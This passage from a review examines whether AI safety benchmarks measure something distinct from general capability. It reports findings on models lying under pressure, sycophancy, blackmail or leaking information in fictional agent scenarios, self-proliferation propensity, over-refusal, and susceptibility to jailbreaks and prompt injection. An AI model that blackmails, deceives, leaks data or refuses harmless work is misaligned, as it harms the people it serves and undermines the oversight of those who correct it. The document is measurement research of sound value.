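The general factor also appears in more recent benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten current benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper describes this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of current testing, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing.

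Tests of a different kind can have a strong common factor of their own. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in their scores across those domains. The share was still 76.8% after the researchers removed what fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) could predict. They conclude that creativity is not just reasoning.

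The second figure is a share of the variation left over after accounting for fluid reasoning, so it would be the same whether fluid reasoning had predicted a tenth of the original differences or nine tenths. Still, the remaining pattern suggests that models differ in creative tasks in a way that a reasoning score misses. None of the twelve benchmarks in the 2024 score tests creative work.

At the other extreme, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divide mathematics alone into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. They used a language model and human experts to label which abilities each question needs, then estimated 41 models' levels of each ability. For the 19 abilities with enough questions, the estimates from different benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.66. The estimates also predicted fairly well which unseen questions a model would answer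 correctly.

Such a profile can help a developer find weaknesses, but it isn't evidence of 35 independent abilities, because Zhang and colleagues defined the list in advance. A single general factor would also make estimates agree across benchmarks. Showing that algebra is a separate ability would require algebra estimates from two benchmarks to agree with each other more than with estimates of other abilities, such as geometry.

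Overall, the studies support a strong common factor on written benchmarks, with some smaller dimensions alongside it, but they don't establish what causes the common factor. One general score is probably a reasonable starting point for a capabilities correlation. When a safety benchmark depends heavily on one kind of skill, it is worth calculating the correlation again with a narrower score.

### What happens when the benchmarks saturate

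A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Most of the benchmarks in the 2024 set are now saturated for leading models, and much of the remaining difference between their scores is chance. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test questions. If a model's true success rate is 96%, its measured score has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points, so a half-point gap between two such models means very little. Errors in the answer key make scores even less reliable, because a model can lose points for correct answers.

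Standardising the results then magnifies the noise. Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives a saturated benchmark, where models differ by a few tenths of a point, the same spread as a harder one where they differ by 40 points, so the two would count equally in a plain average. PCA gives some protection because it puts little weight on a benchmark that doesn't correlate with the others. Suppose eight of the twelve benchmarks contained only noise, while the other four still had correlations of 0.675 with each other. On a very large panel, PCA would give the eight almost no weight, so the score would rest on the other four, and the first component's share of the variance would fall to about 25%. On a small panel, chance correlations would give the noisy benchmarks some weight.

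Including older, weaker models can hide the problem. Their scores still vary on every benchmark, which keeps the correlations and the share of variance explained by the first component high. The capabilities score will separate weak models from strong ones but may order the strong ones almost at random. A designer can check this by repeating the PCA on only the strongest models, if there are enough of them.

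A noisy capabilities score pulls the capabilities correlation towards zero. In classical test theory, if only the capabilities score contains noise,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the score's variation that isn't noise. The formula applies to Pearson correlations and is only a rough guide for ranks. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.80 would come out at about 0.57. A safety benchmark could therefore look more distinct from capability than it is because the capabilities score no longer works properly.

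A benchmark can also be too hard for a panel. In the data that Ilić and Gignac used, the median model scored 82% on HellaSwag but only 8.6% on GSM8K, so GSM8K was useful for comparing strong models but not much use for comparing the weaker half. It may now separate small models well but barely distinguish the leading ones.

### Alternatives for a current panel

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho and colleagues set out the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It resembles the models that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers:

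expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b (C_m − D_b)])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α_b is 1, models with capabilities of 4 and 6 would score 98.2% and 99.8% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 27% and 73% on one with a difficulty of 5. The harder benchmark separates these two models better, but the easy one still helps place weaker models on the same scale.

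Unlike PCA in the original procedure, this method doesn't need a result for every model on every benchmark, only enough overlap to link the models together. It mainly omits differences in what models are good at, because each model has a single C_m. The index can give the same value to a model that is better at programming and one that is better at interpreting images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, with relatively strong results on agentic tasks and weaker ones on vision and mathematics.

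A simpler option is to average a few tests that leading models still find hard. Fewer tests don't necessarily make the score much noisier. If k tests have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their average is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.675, this gives 0.96 for twelve tests and 0.86 for three. The smaller composite loses more in breadth. Hard tests tend to concentrate on advanced mathematics, science and programming, so a composite of three may leave out common sense, reading and most other knowledge. It will also fail to separate small models if they all score near zero. If the safety benchmark resembles one of the three tests, that test will strongly influence the result.

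Training compute doesn't depend on a choice of tests, so it is a useful check on the other scores. A shared question format can't inflate its correlation with a safety benchmark, for example. But compute doesn't reflect how developers use it, including the quality of their data and much of their work after the initial training. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied include the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a later version trained to follow instructions. Both are listed with 300 billion training tokens, and the usual formula gives each about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. They would therefore tie on compute, even though instruction training can change what a model is able to do. Many developers also don't publish the figures needed to estimate compute.

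Compute also predicts some metrics better than others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across families of models. On ARC Challenge, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, out of everything they might have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Counting only the probabilities of the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, because accuracy also depends on how likely the model finds each wrong option. Averaging over many questions smooths out much of this variation, so compute can still rank models well on a whole benchmark, but it is less reliable for a safety benchmark with few questions.

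Finally, a designer could use a measure of agentic skill, such as the share of multi-step software tasks that a model completes with tools, or the length of the tasks it can finish. The 2024 score leaves out this skill entirely. Such tests are expensive to run, and their results depend partly on the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Many of the tasks involve programming, so a model with wide knowledge but little coding skill would rank low. This measure may be the most relevant comparison for a safety benchmark in which the model acts as an agent, but a broad index would be more suitable for a test of short factual answers.

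## Which safety benchmarks track capability?

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024 tracked capability. Among chat models, tests of reading, factual knowledge and moral judgement had the highest correlations. Tests of jailbreak resistance had weak negative correlations, while one test of sycophancy and one of hazardous knowledge had strong negative ones. Later studies used newer models and other measures of capability, and their results vary as widely.

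### The 2024 panel and its reference points

Ren and colleagues ran dozens of safety benchmarks on 26 chat models and 27 base models. The chat models came from eight developers and had between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. Eight were from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family and five from Meta's Llama families. All dated from 2024 or earlier and were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the panel includes no version of GPT, Claude or Gemini.

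Ren and colleagues use the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, as a reference point for the size of a correlation. The two tests aim to measure much the same thing, and their scores have a correlation of 0.815. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other across the chat models. They argue that a safety benchmark with a similarly high capabilities correlation is not clearly distinct from capability. They call correlations below 0.40 low.

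The 0.40 threshold is a convention. At a correlation of 0.40, capability accounts for 16% of the variation in how models rank on safety, compared with 66% at 0.815. The labels for correlations between these two values are looser, and Ren and colleagues call 0.578 moderate, for example.

The table gives a selection of their results for chat models. All scores are oriented so that higher means safer.

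| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about a long passage | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Judge everyday situations by common moral standards | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Decide whether one statement follows from another, on items that fooled earlier models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Pick the true answer from a list that includes common misconceptions | 0.812 |
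| MT-Bench | Hold short conversations, which another model grades | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.777 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answer a question about people when the text supplies the answer | 0.768 |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about safety | 0.717 |
| AdvGLUE | Answer language questions with deliberately altered wording | 0.655 |
| Chatbot Arena | Give answers that users prefer to another model's | 0.621 |
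| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as a word count | 0.578 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decide on loans, scholarships and the like without favouring a group | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid finding stereotyped sentences more likely than similar ones | 0.285 |
| RuLES, red team | Keep to fixed rules when a user tries to get round them | 0.161 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refuse harmful requests that a user makes openly | −0.182 |
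| HarmBench, GCG attack | Refuse the same requests under attack | −0.284 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refuse the same requests under attack | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Decline to guess when the text leaves the answer open | −0.373 |
| HarmBench, TAP attack | Refuse the same requests under attack | −0.428 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for chemical, cyber or biological weapons | −0.811, −0.860, −0.875 |

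These figures describe the chat models of that time. Base models gave similar results on most tests, though a few correlations changed sign.

Replacing the capabilities score with training compute made little difference to the high correlations. The correlation for QuALITY rose from 0.888 to 0.916, and the one for GPQA fell from 0.777 to 0.772. The correlations for the three jailbreak attacks moved closer to zero, to between −0.092 and −0.225, though the compute figures leave out five of the models.

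"Safetywashing" applies the word "low" to signed values, so a strongly negative correlation also counts as low. One of its tables groups sycophancy with the low correlations, although at −0.668 it is slightly further from zero than Chatbot Arena at 0.621. Sycophancy scores therefore track capability about as closely as Arena scores do, but in the opposite direction.

### How many is "about half"?

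Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of AI safety benchmarks often capture factors closely tied to general capability and training compute. In their main results, they report capabilities correlations for 18 language benchmarks, counting WMDP as one and excluding the calibration measures, which they compared with accuracy instead. Nine of the 18 correlations are above 0.40, but only six reach 0.675, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

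The share depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues chose and how one counts them. The 18 include three kinds of attack on the same set of 410 harmful behaviours, and counting those as one benchmark would make the share nine out of 16. The disambiguated part of BBQ isn't among the 18 because they discuss it separately, as an example of a test that developers misuse. The collection also leaves out areas such as transparency and the detection of hidden backdoors, which had no well-established benchmarks at the time. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of this collection, but it isn't an estimate of the share among all safety benchmarks.

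### Similar names, different correlations

A benchmark's name often didn't show how it correlated with capability. The two parts of BBQ concern the same social groups, yet one had a correlation of 0.768 and the other −0.373. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, had a correlation of about 0.89 for dialogue, 0.342 for summaries and 0.184 for answers to questions. Correlations for CybersecEval 2, a collection of cybersecurity tests, ranged from −0.858 for the rate of safe suggestions in one part to 0.404 for the rate of safe responses in another.

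The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o graded. The share of truthful answers correlated with capability at 0.328, the share of informative answers at 0.231, and a score combining the two at 0.729. This makes sense because a weak model can avoid falsehoods by saying it has no comment, and it can give informative answers that are wrong, but it has to know the answer to be both truthful and informative.

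Combining the parts of a benchmark into one score can also raise its correlation with capability. The five parts of ETHICS have correlations between 0.388 and 0.750, while the whole benchmark has 0.822. This is probably because the parts' individual quirks and random errors partly cancel out in the total, while capability affects every part. A designer who reports only the total could therefore miss a part that is more distinct from capability, such as deontology (duties and obligations), at 0.388.

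AdvGLUE alters questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark, so the two versions can be compared. The original questions have a capabilities correlation of 0.617 and the altered ones 0.655, so the alterations did not make the test any more distinct from capability. AdvGLUE++, a later version with stronger attacks, has a lower correlation of 0.458, which is still above the threshold.

RuLES, which gives models 14 text-based scenarios with rules to follow, shows a clearer drop. Its correlation with capabilities is 0.416 when the test is straightforward, 0.235 when the user writes about something unrelated to the rules, and 0.161 when the user tries to make the model break them. More capable models were moderately better at following simple rules, but they mostly lost this advantage when users tried to make them break the rules.

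### Could anyone have predicted the results?

Ren and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmarks will be uncorrelated with capability. One argument they examine is that smarter AI systems will be more moral, because intelligence and helpfulness towards others are correlated in people. The result for ETHICS seems to support this, but more capable models were also more sycophantic. The argument is about moral behaviour in general, while the benchmarks measure several kinds of it.

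Other intuitions matched the measured correlations. One argument against research on aligning models with human preferences is that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them will make it more capable in general. This fits the results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues omit the arguments about WMDP because they consider its negative correlation obvious in advance.

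Ren and colleagues tentatively propose a distinction between tests of moral knowledge and tests of behavioural tendencies, which they call propensities. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while the sycophancy test measures what the model does. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring a benchmark's correlation with capabilities, and they apply it only to ethics benchmarks.

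It fits much of the table above, however. The highest correlations come mostly from tests of what a model knows or understands, and the correlations are much weaker for tests of refusing harmful requests or keeping to rules. WMDP also tests knowledge, and its correlations would be strongly positive without the inverted scoring. MT-Bench and IFEval are exceptions, because both test how a model responds but have correlations above 0.40. MACHIAVELLI, the set of adventure games, could also test the distinction, but the two versions of the paper report different signs for its correlations.

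Test format is a competing explanation. QuALITY, ETHICS, ANLI, GPQA, BBQ and the first version of TruthfulQA all give the model a fixed set of answers, as do most of the benchmarks in the capabilities score. In the jailbreak tests, the model writes a response and a grader assesses it. Format can't explain everything, since TruthfulQA kept a correlation of 0.729 when models wrote their own answers, and both parts of BBQ use the same format. The 2024 results alone can't show how much is due to format and how much to the difference between knowledge and behaviour.

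### A wider set of benchmarks in 2026

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the September 2026 study of 56 benchmarks (39 on safety and 17 on capability), provides some evidence on both questions. It covers 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families, including closed models and open models with up to 685 billion parameters. After removing eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer format, the researchers compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They did not calculate a capabilities score.

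In four safety categories (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour), the benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. The correlations with capability were strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models ranked as less safe on these tests.

The researchers also analyzed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability level for both tests, and another that gives it a separate level for each. They compared how well the two predicted held-out answers using the AUC, which is the chance that a prediction method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate levels raised the AUC by only 0.012 on average for pairs of capability tests, and by the same amount when one test was about ethics and the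 other about capability. A single ability level therefore described an ethics test and a capability test together about as well as it described two capability tests.

Refusal and over-refusal gave a very different result. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Using separate levels for the two categories raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair.

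The study confirms at least the direction of the earlier result for BBQ. The researchers examined accuracy, which developers report more often than BBQ's other score. On average, accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 stronger than its correlation with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They point out that a model may choose a stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

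In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, a model predicts from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores well if its predictions are similar across groups. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to score worse on this benchmark. The researchers suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequality may reproduce it in its predictions.

The researchers tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a category or when they share a scoring format. When they divided the benchmarks into three scoring formats, both category and format had an effect, but the coefficient for format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of category disappeared. This analysis covered only reasoning,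 comprehension and refusal benchmarks, but it still gives good reason to suspect that format contributes to the gap between multiple-choice and jailbreak tests in the 2024 results.

### Agents that succeed but don't behave

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly use questions or short exchanges. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They asked whether a developer choosing between models could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and included closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

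The study used four safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of what an agent did and decides which ones are unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks. Only five models had results for AgentDojo, too few for a useful correlation.

Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU (500 questions) and GPQA (198 questions). They ran both tests themselves under one procedure, which avoids differences in how developers test their own models. But the combined score measures what they call static knowledge and doesn't cover tool use or planning.

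They also collected three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. The first is success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second is how often a model avoids blackmailing anyone or leaking information across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third is the safety of its responses to 50 forbidden prompts under three jailbreak templates. The study's best-known correlations are between capability and these three outcomes.

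| Score | Models | Capability measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (τ²-bench) | 20 | Composite | 0.60 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks | 21 | Composite | −0.44 |
| Jailbreak safety | 21 | Composite | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, F1 | 20 | MMLU; GPQA | 0.76; 0.62 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 20 | MMLU; GPQA | 0.71; 0.49 |
| R-Judge, specificity | 20 | MMLU; GPQA | 0.16; 0.07 |
| InjecAgent | 18 | GPQA | 0.30 |
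| AgentHarm | 18 | GPQA | 0.12 |

The figures for InjecAgent and AgentHarm are Spearman correlations calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models. These figures rely on developers' published GPQA results, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

More capable models completed more customer-service tasks, but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. Some models departed far from this trend. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which had the highest GPQA score of the 18 models, did so in 1%.

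The difference between the two outcomes is better supported than the negative correlation. When Wang and colleagues resampled the models to estimate uncertainty, the 95% interval for the −0.44 correlation ran from −0.85 to 0.09, which includes zero. On the 20 models with both outcomes, the two correlations differed by about 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The negative correlation was also weaker, at −0.16, on a larger set of models that included some from 2026.

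R-Judge tests whether models recognise unsafe records, so the 2024 distinction between knowledge and behaviour would predict a high correlation with capability. The actual correlation depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on unsafe and harmless records, tracked MMLU closely, but specificity, the success rate on harmless records alone, hardly tracked it.

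R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 had the highest correlations of the three, but it is seriously flawed because a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The two acting benchmarks have correlations of 0.30 and 0.12, both below the 0.40 threshold. Llama-3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models despite the second-lowest GPQA score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Some of the weaker models may therefore score well because they can't complete the tasks.

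AgentHarm scores do correlate with scores on the jailbreak test. Across 19 models, Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This is the association that remains after removing what capability predicts in each score. Some correlation is expected because both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests. The result suggests that models differ consistently in their compliance for reasons that MMLU and GPQA don't capture.

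### Other measurements of behaviour

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a similarly weak relationship between safety and capability on another agentic test. The benchmark measures how inclined models are to act unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, where a model tries to spread itself. Across the models tested, safety had a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 with Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was also among the most inclined to act unsafely. Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less inclined to do so than most models rated above it.

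This figure is similar to a capabilities correlation, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results because it uses a Pearson correlation instead of a rank correlation and measures capability by how much users like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same Arena ratings as a safety benchmark, with a capabilities correlation of 0.621. The ratings therefore partly reflect capability, but less directly than a set of knowledge and reasoning tests does.

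MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, measures honesty and accuracy on the same facts, so a difference in subject matter can't explain why accuracy correlates positively with compute (0.873) and honesty negatively (−0.599). Ren and colleagues calculated both correlations on models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families.

MASK contains 1,500 scenarios, and the share of lies among ten well-known models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The grading seems reasonably sound, as it agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure to lie, whether it had lied, its answers matched the grading in 83.6% of cases.

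A model's honesty score can also change while its size stays the same. An instruction to be honest raised Llama-2 7B's score by 12.2 percentage points and Llama-2 13B's by 8.8. This supports the view that the score depends on how developers train and instruct a model, as well as on how much compute they use.

However, the negative correlation may make larger models look less honest than they are. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently has no clear belief to contradict, so the benchmark counts this as not lying. Larger models were more often consistent, so they had more chances to lie. This difference could account for some of the −0.599. Recalculating the correlation using only the scenarios in which each model had a consistent belief would remove this effect.

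## How much does the answer depend on the models tested?

A capabilities correlation depends on both the benchmark and the models tested. Using different models with the same questions and scoring rules can weaken the correlation, strengthen it or reverse its sign. Ren and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks on both base and chat models, and they report both sets of results in their appendix.

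### Base models against chat models

The two panels contain nearly the same models at different stages of training. Each of the 26 chat models has a counterpart among the 27 base models, where the only extra is Yi 9B, although the versions differ slightly for Mistral 7B and the two Gemma models. Size, developer and original training text therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two columns below. Most of it probably comes from what developers did to the models after the original training, and from how each kind of model handles the test format.

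| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| GPQA | 0.804 | 0.777 |
| ETHICS | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| TruthfulQA, share of truthful written answers | 0.747 | 0.328 |
| TruthfulQA, share of informative written answers | −0.491 | 0.231 |
| IFEval | 0.166 | 0.578 |
| CybersecEval 2, requests for help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | −0.196 | 0.404 |
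| CrowS-Pairs | −0.316 | 0.285 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 0.308 | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | 0.083 | −0.529 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.655 | −0.182 |
| HarmBench, GCG attack | −0.615 | −0.284 |
| HarmBench, TAP attack | −0.787 | −0.428 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 |
| WMDP, all parts | −0.906 | −0.886 |

Ren and colleagues use chat models for their main results and remark that the analysis does not change markedly with base models. Their results support this at their own threshold of 0.40. Of the 18 language benchmarks in their main results, 15 have an overall correlation for both chat and base models. All 15 fall on the same side of the threshold for both types of model, with six above it and nine below.

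But the threshold applies to signed values, so −0.792 and −0.314 both count as low. The first means that capability largely determines how base models rank on resisting human-written jailbreaks, while the second is a weak relationship. Some benchmarks outside the main results are also above the threshold for only one type of model: IFEval and the MITRE part of CybersecEval 2 for chat models, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA for base models.

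Correlations changed little between the panels for tests of knowledge and reading, but they changed more for tests of how a model responds. On IFEval, one reason is that even a very capable base model may continue the text of an instruction instead of obeying it. Chat training teaches all the models to attempt the task, so their scores then depend more on how capable they are.

The meaning of a TruthfulQA score can also depend on the models tested. More capable base models gave truthful answers more often but informative answers less often, perhaps because they were more evasive. Among chat models, the shares of truthful and informative answers both rose slightly with capability.

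The uncertainty over the sign of the MACHIAVELLI correlations doesn't affect this comparison, since reversing the scores would change the sign in both columns. However, the benchmark's other two measures hardly differed between the panels (−0.543 and −0.461 for power, −0.483 and −0.499 for utility). MACHIAVELLI scores are so close together that small differences could have reordered the models on violations.

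### How safety training loosens the link

On jailbreak benchmarks, the safety scores of base models have a strong negative correlation with capabilities because the scores largely measure incompetence. A base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it continues the text with whatever is likely to come next. A weak model drifts off the subject or writes something too vague to be useful, and the attack counts as a failure. A strong model is more likely to write what the attacker wanted, which lowers its safety score.

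Safety training gives models another way to score well, because a capable model can understand the request and still refuse it. How often it refuses depends on how much effort its developer put into safety training, which varies between developers. A small model with extensive safety training may therefore outrank a larger one with little, or the reverse.

For human-written jailbreaks, capability accounts for about 63% of the variation in how base models rank but only 10% for chat models, based on the squared correlations.

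A second possible explanation is that stronger models may learn to refuse more reliably from the same training, or that developers may train their best models more thoroughly. Either would offset strong models' greater ability to do harm and move the correlation towards zero, even if developers' efforts didn't vary at random. In that case, better training could eventually make the correlation positive, whereas under the first explanation it should stay near zero as long as developers' efforts differ.

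The size of the shift varied by type of harm. With the TAP attack, the correlation for harassment requests went from −0.771 among base models to −0.343 among chat models, but for misinformation it only went from −0.745 to −0.568. Developers may have trained their models less thoroughly to refuse misinformation, although the figures alone can't establish that.

For sycophancy, the correlation barely changed. We would expect this if developers had done little to train against sycophancy, or had done so in ways that didn't change the order of the models. Base and chat models could still differ in how sycophantic they were, because a correlation doesn't change if every model gets worse by the same amount. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the root mean square calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, with no major change in its correlation with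 accuracy.

### Nineteen more models

A panel can also change because new models come out. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added new models to their panel to test whether the negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks would hold. When they recalculated the capability scores with the new models included, the correlation for the original 21 models changed only from −0.44 to −0.45.

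| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First new group | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second new group | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Old and new together | 40 | −0.16 |

Testing only the new models would have shown almost no relationship. Still, the evidence for a real change is weak. The estimated difference between the original and the enlarged panel was +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance variation in which models were available could explain the whole shift.

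Before collecting the second group, Wang and colleagues predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. The pooled correlation is also not an independent check, since more than half of its models are the ones that prompted the question.

They then tested whether a different mix of developers could have caused the shift. They drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged panel, keeping the number from each developer the same as in the original panel. The median correlation across these sets was −0.17, close to the figure for all 40 models, so the mix of developers alone doesn't explain the original result. Newer models may behave differently because of changes in training, but the study doesn't establish this.

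The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety also rose, from +0.08 on 21 models to +0.34 on 41. The interval for this change again includes zero.

### Developers differ

The enlarged panel covers 12 developers. Six of them have at least four models in the panel, enough for Wang and colleagues to calculate a separate correlation for each developer.

| Developer | Jailbreak safety | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Number of models |
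|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Each developer has only four to eight models, so these numbers are very uncertain. Four models would come out in perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24. The table gives little reason to rank the developers, but it shows that the overall correlation of −0.16 doesn't describe a trend they all share.

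Models with similar capability also differed widely in safety. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same capability score, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. To measure such differences across the panel, Wang and colleagues removed the part of each model's safety rank that capability predicts, then compared what remained for seven developers. The effect size is 0 if developers don't differ and 1 if the developer accounts for all the remaining variation. It was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks.

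This fits the idea that safety training varies between developers but doesn't prove it, because the developers' models may also differ in agentic skills, which the capability score leaves out.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

Differences between developers can do more than add noise. They can produce a correlation with the opposite sign to the one found within every developer. Suppose two developers have three models each, with these invented scores:

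| | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Developer B | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each developer, the more capable model is always the safer one, so ρ is +1 for both. To pool the six models, we rank them all together. The capability ranks from lowest to highest are 1 to 6, and the matching safety ranks are 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Every model's two ranks differ by 3, so the squared differences add up to 54 and

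ρ = 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35) = −0.54

The top line of the full formula for ρ adds up the products of the two rank deviations. It splits into a part within developers and a part between them:

within developers: 2 + 2 = +4

between developers: 6 × (−1.5 × 1.5) = −13.5

The sum is −9.5. Dividing by 17.5, the spread of the ranks, gives −0.54 again. Developer B's models are on average more capable and less safe, and this outweighs the positive trend within each group. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

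Both answers are correct. Someone choosing among these six models should know that the more capable ones are less safe, but the trend within developer B is a better guide to whether B's next, more capable model will score as safer. The pattern can also be reversed. If safety were 3, 2, 1 for developer A and 9, 8, 7 for developer B, each developer would have a ρ of −1, but the pooled ρ would be +0.54. A benchmark could then seem to track capability only because the developer with the strongest models also did the most safety training.

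Wang and colleagues' enlarged panel doesn't show a clear reversal. For blackmail and leaks, the correlation within developers averaged −0.14, almost the same as the pooled correlation of −0.16.

However, reversals do occur in real language-model data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examines whether training in one language carries over better to another when a model's internal representations of the two are more similar. On a task of finding names in text, the correlation between similarity and performance was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within three models, each with 132 results. When all 396 results were pooled, it was −0.18. The sign reversed because one model, AfriBERTa, had the highest average similarity but the lowest average performance.

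A correlation between benchmarks can also change sign when researchers select different models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared MATH with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The correlation was about +0.50 across 4,576 models from a public leaderboard, but −0.64 across 188 mostly well-known models with more detailed published results.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the sizes of the models in each set, but their results give this only limited support. When they controlled for parameter count, the correlation was still +0.32 in the large set (using the 3,502 models with known sizes) and −0.63 in the small set. If size were the main cause, controlling for it should have brought the two correlations much closer together. Sha and Zhao accept that selection or training style may also matter within the small set.

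Both tests measure capability, so the result also raises a problem for the capabilities score itself. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of r, no weighted average of the two with positive weights can correlate with both at more than

√[(1 + r) / 2]

For r = −0.64, the limit is 0.42. On that panel, a single score couldn't represent both skills well, and a capabilities correlation would depend heavily on which of the two the designer included. Correlations between other pairs are much more stable. BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets tested.

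### When all the models are strong

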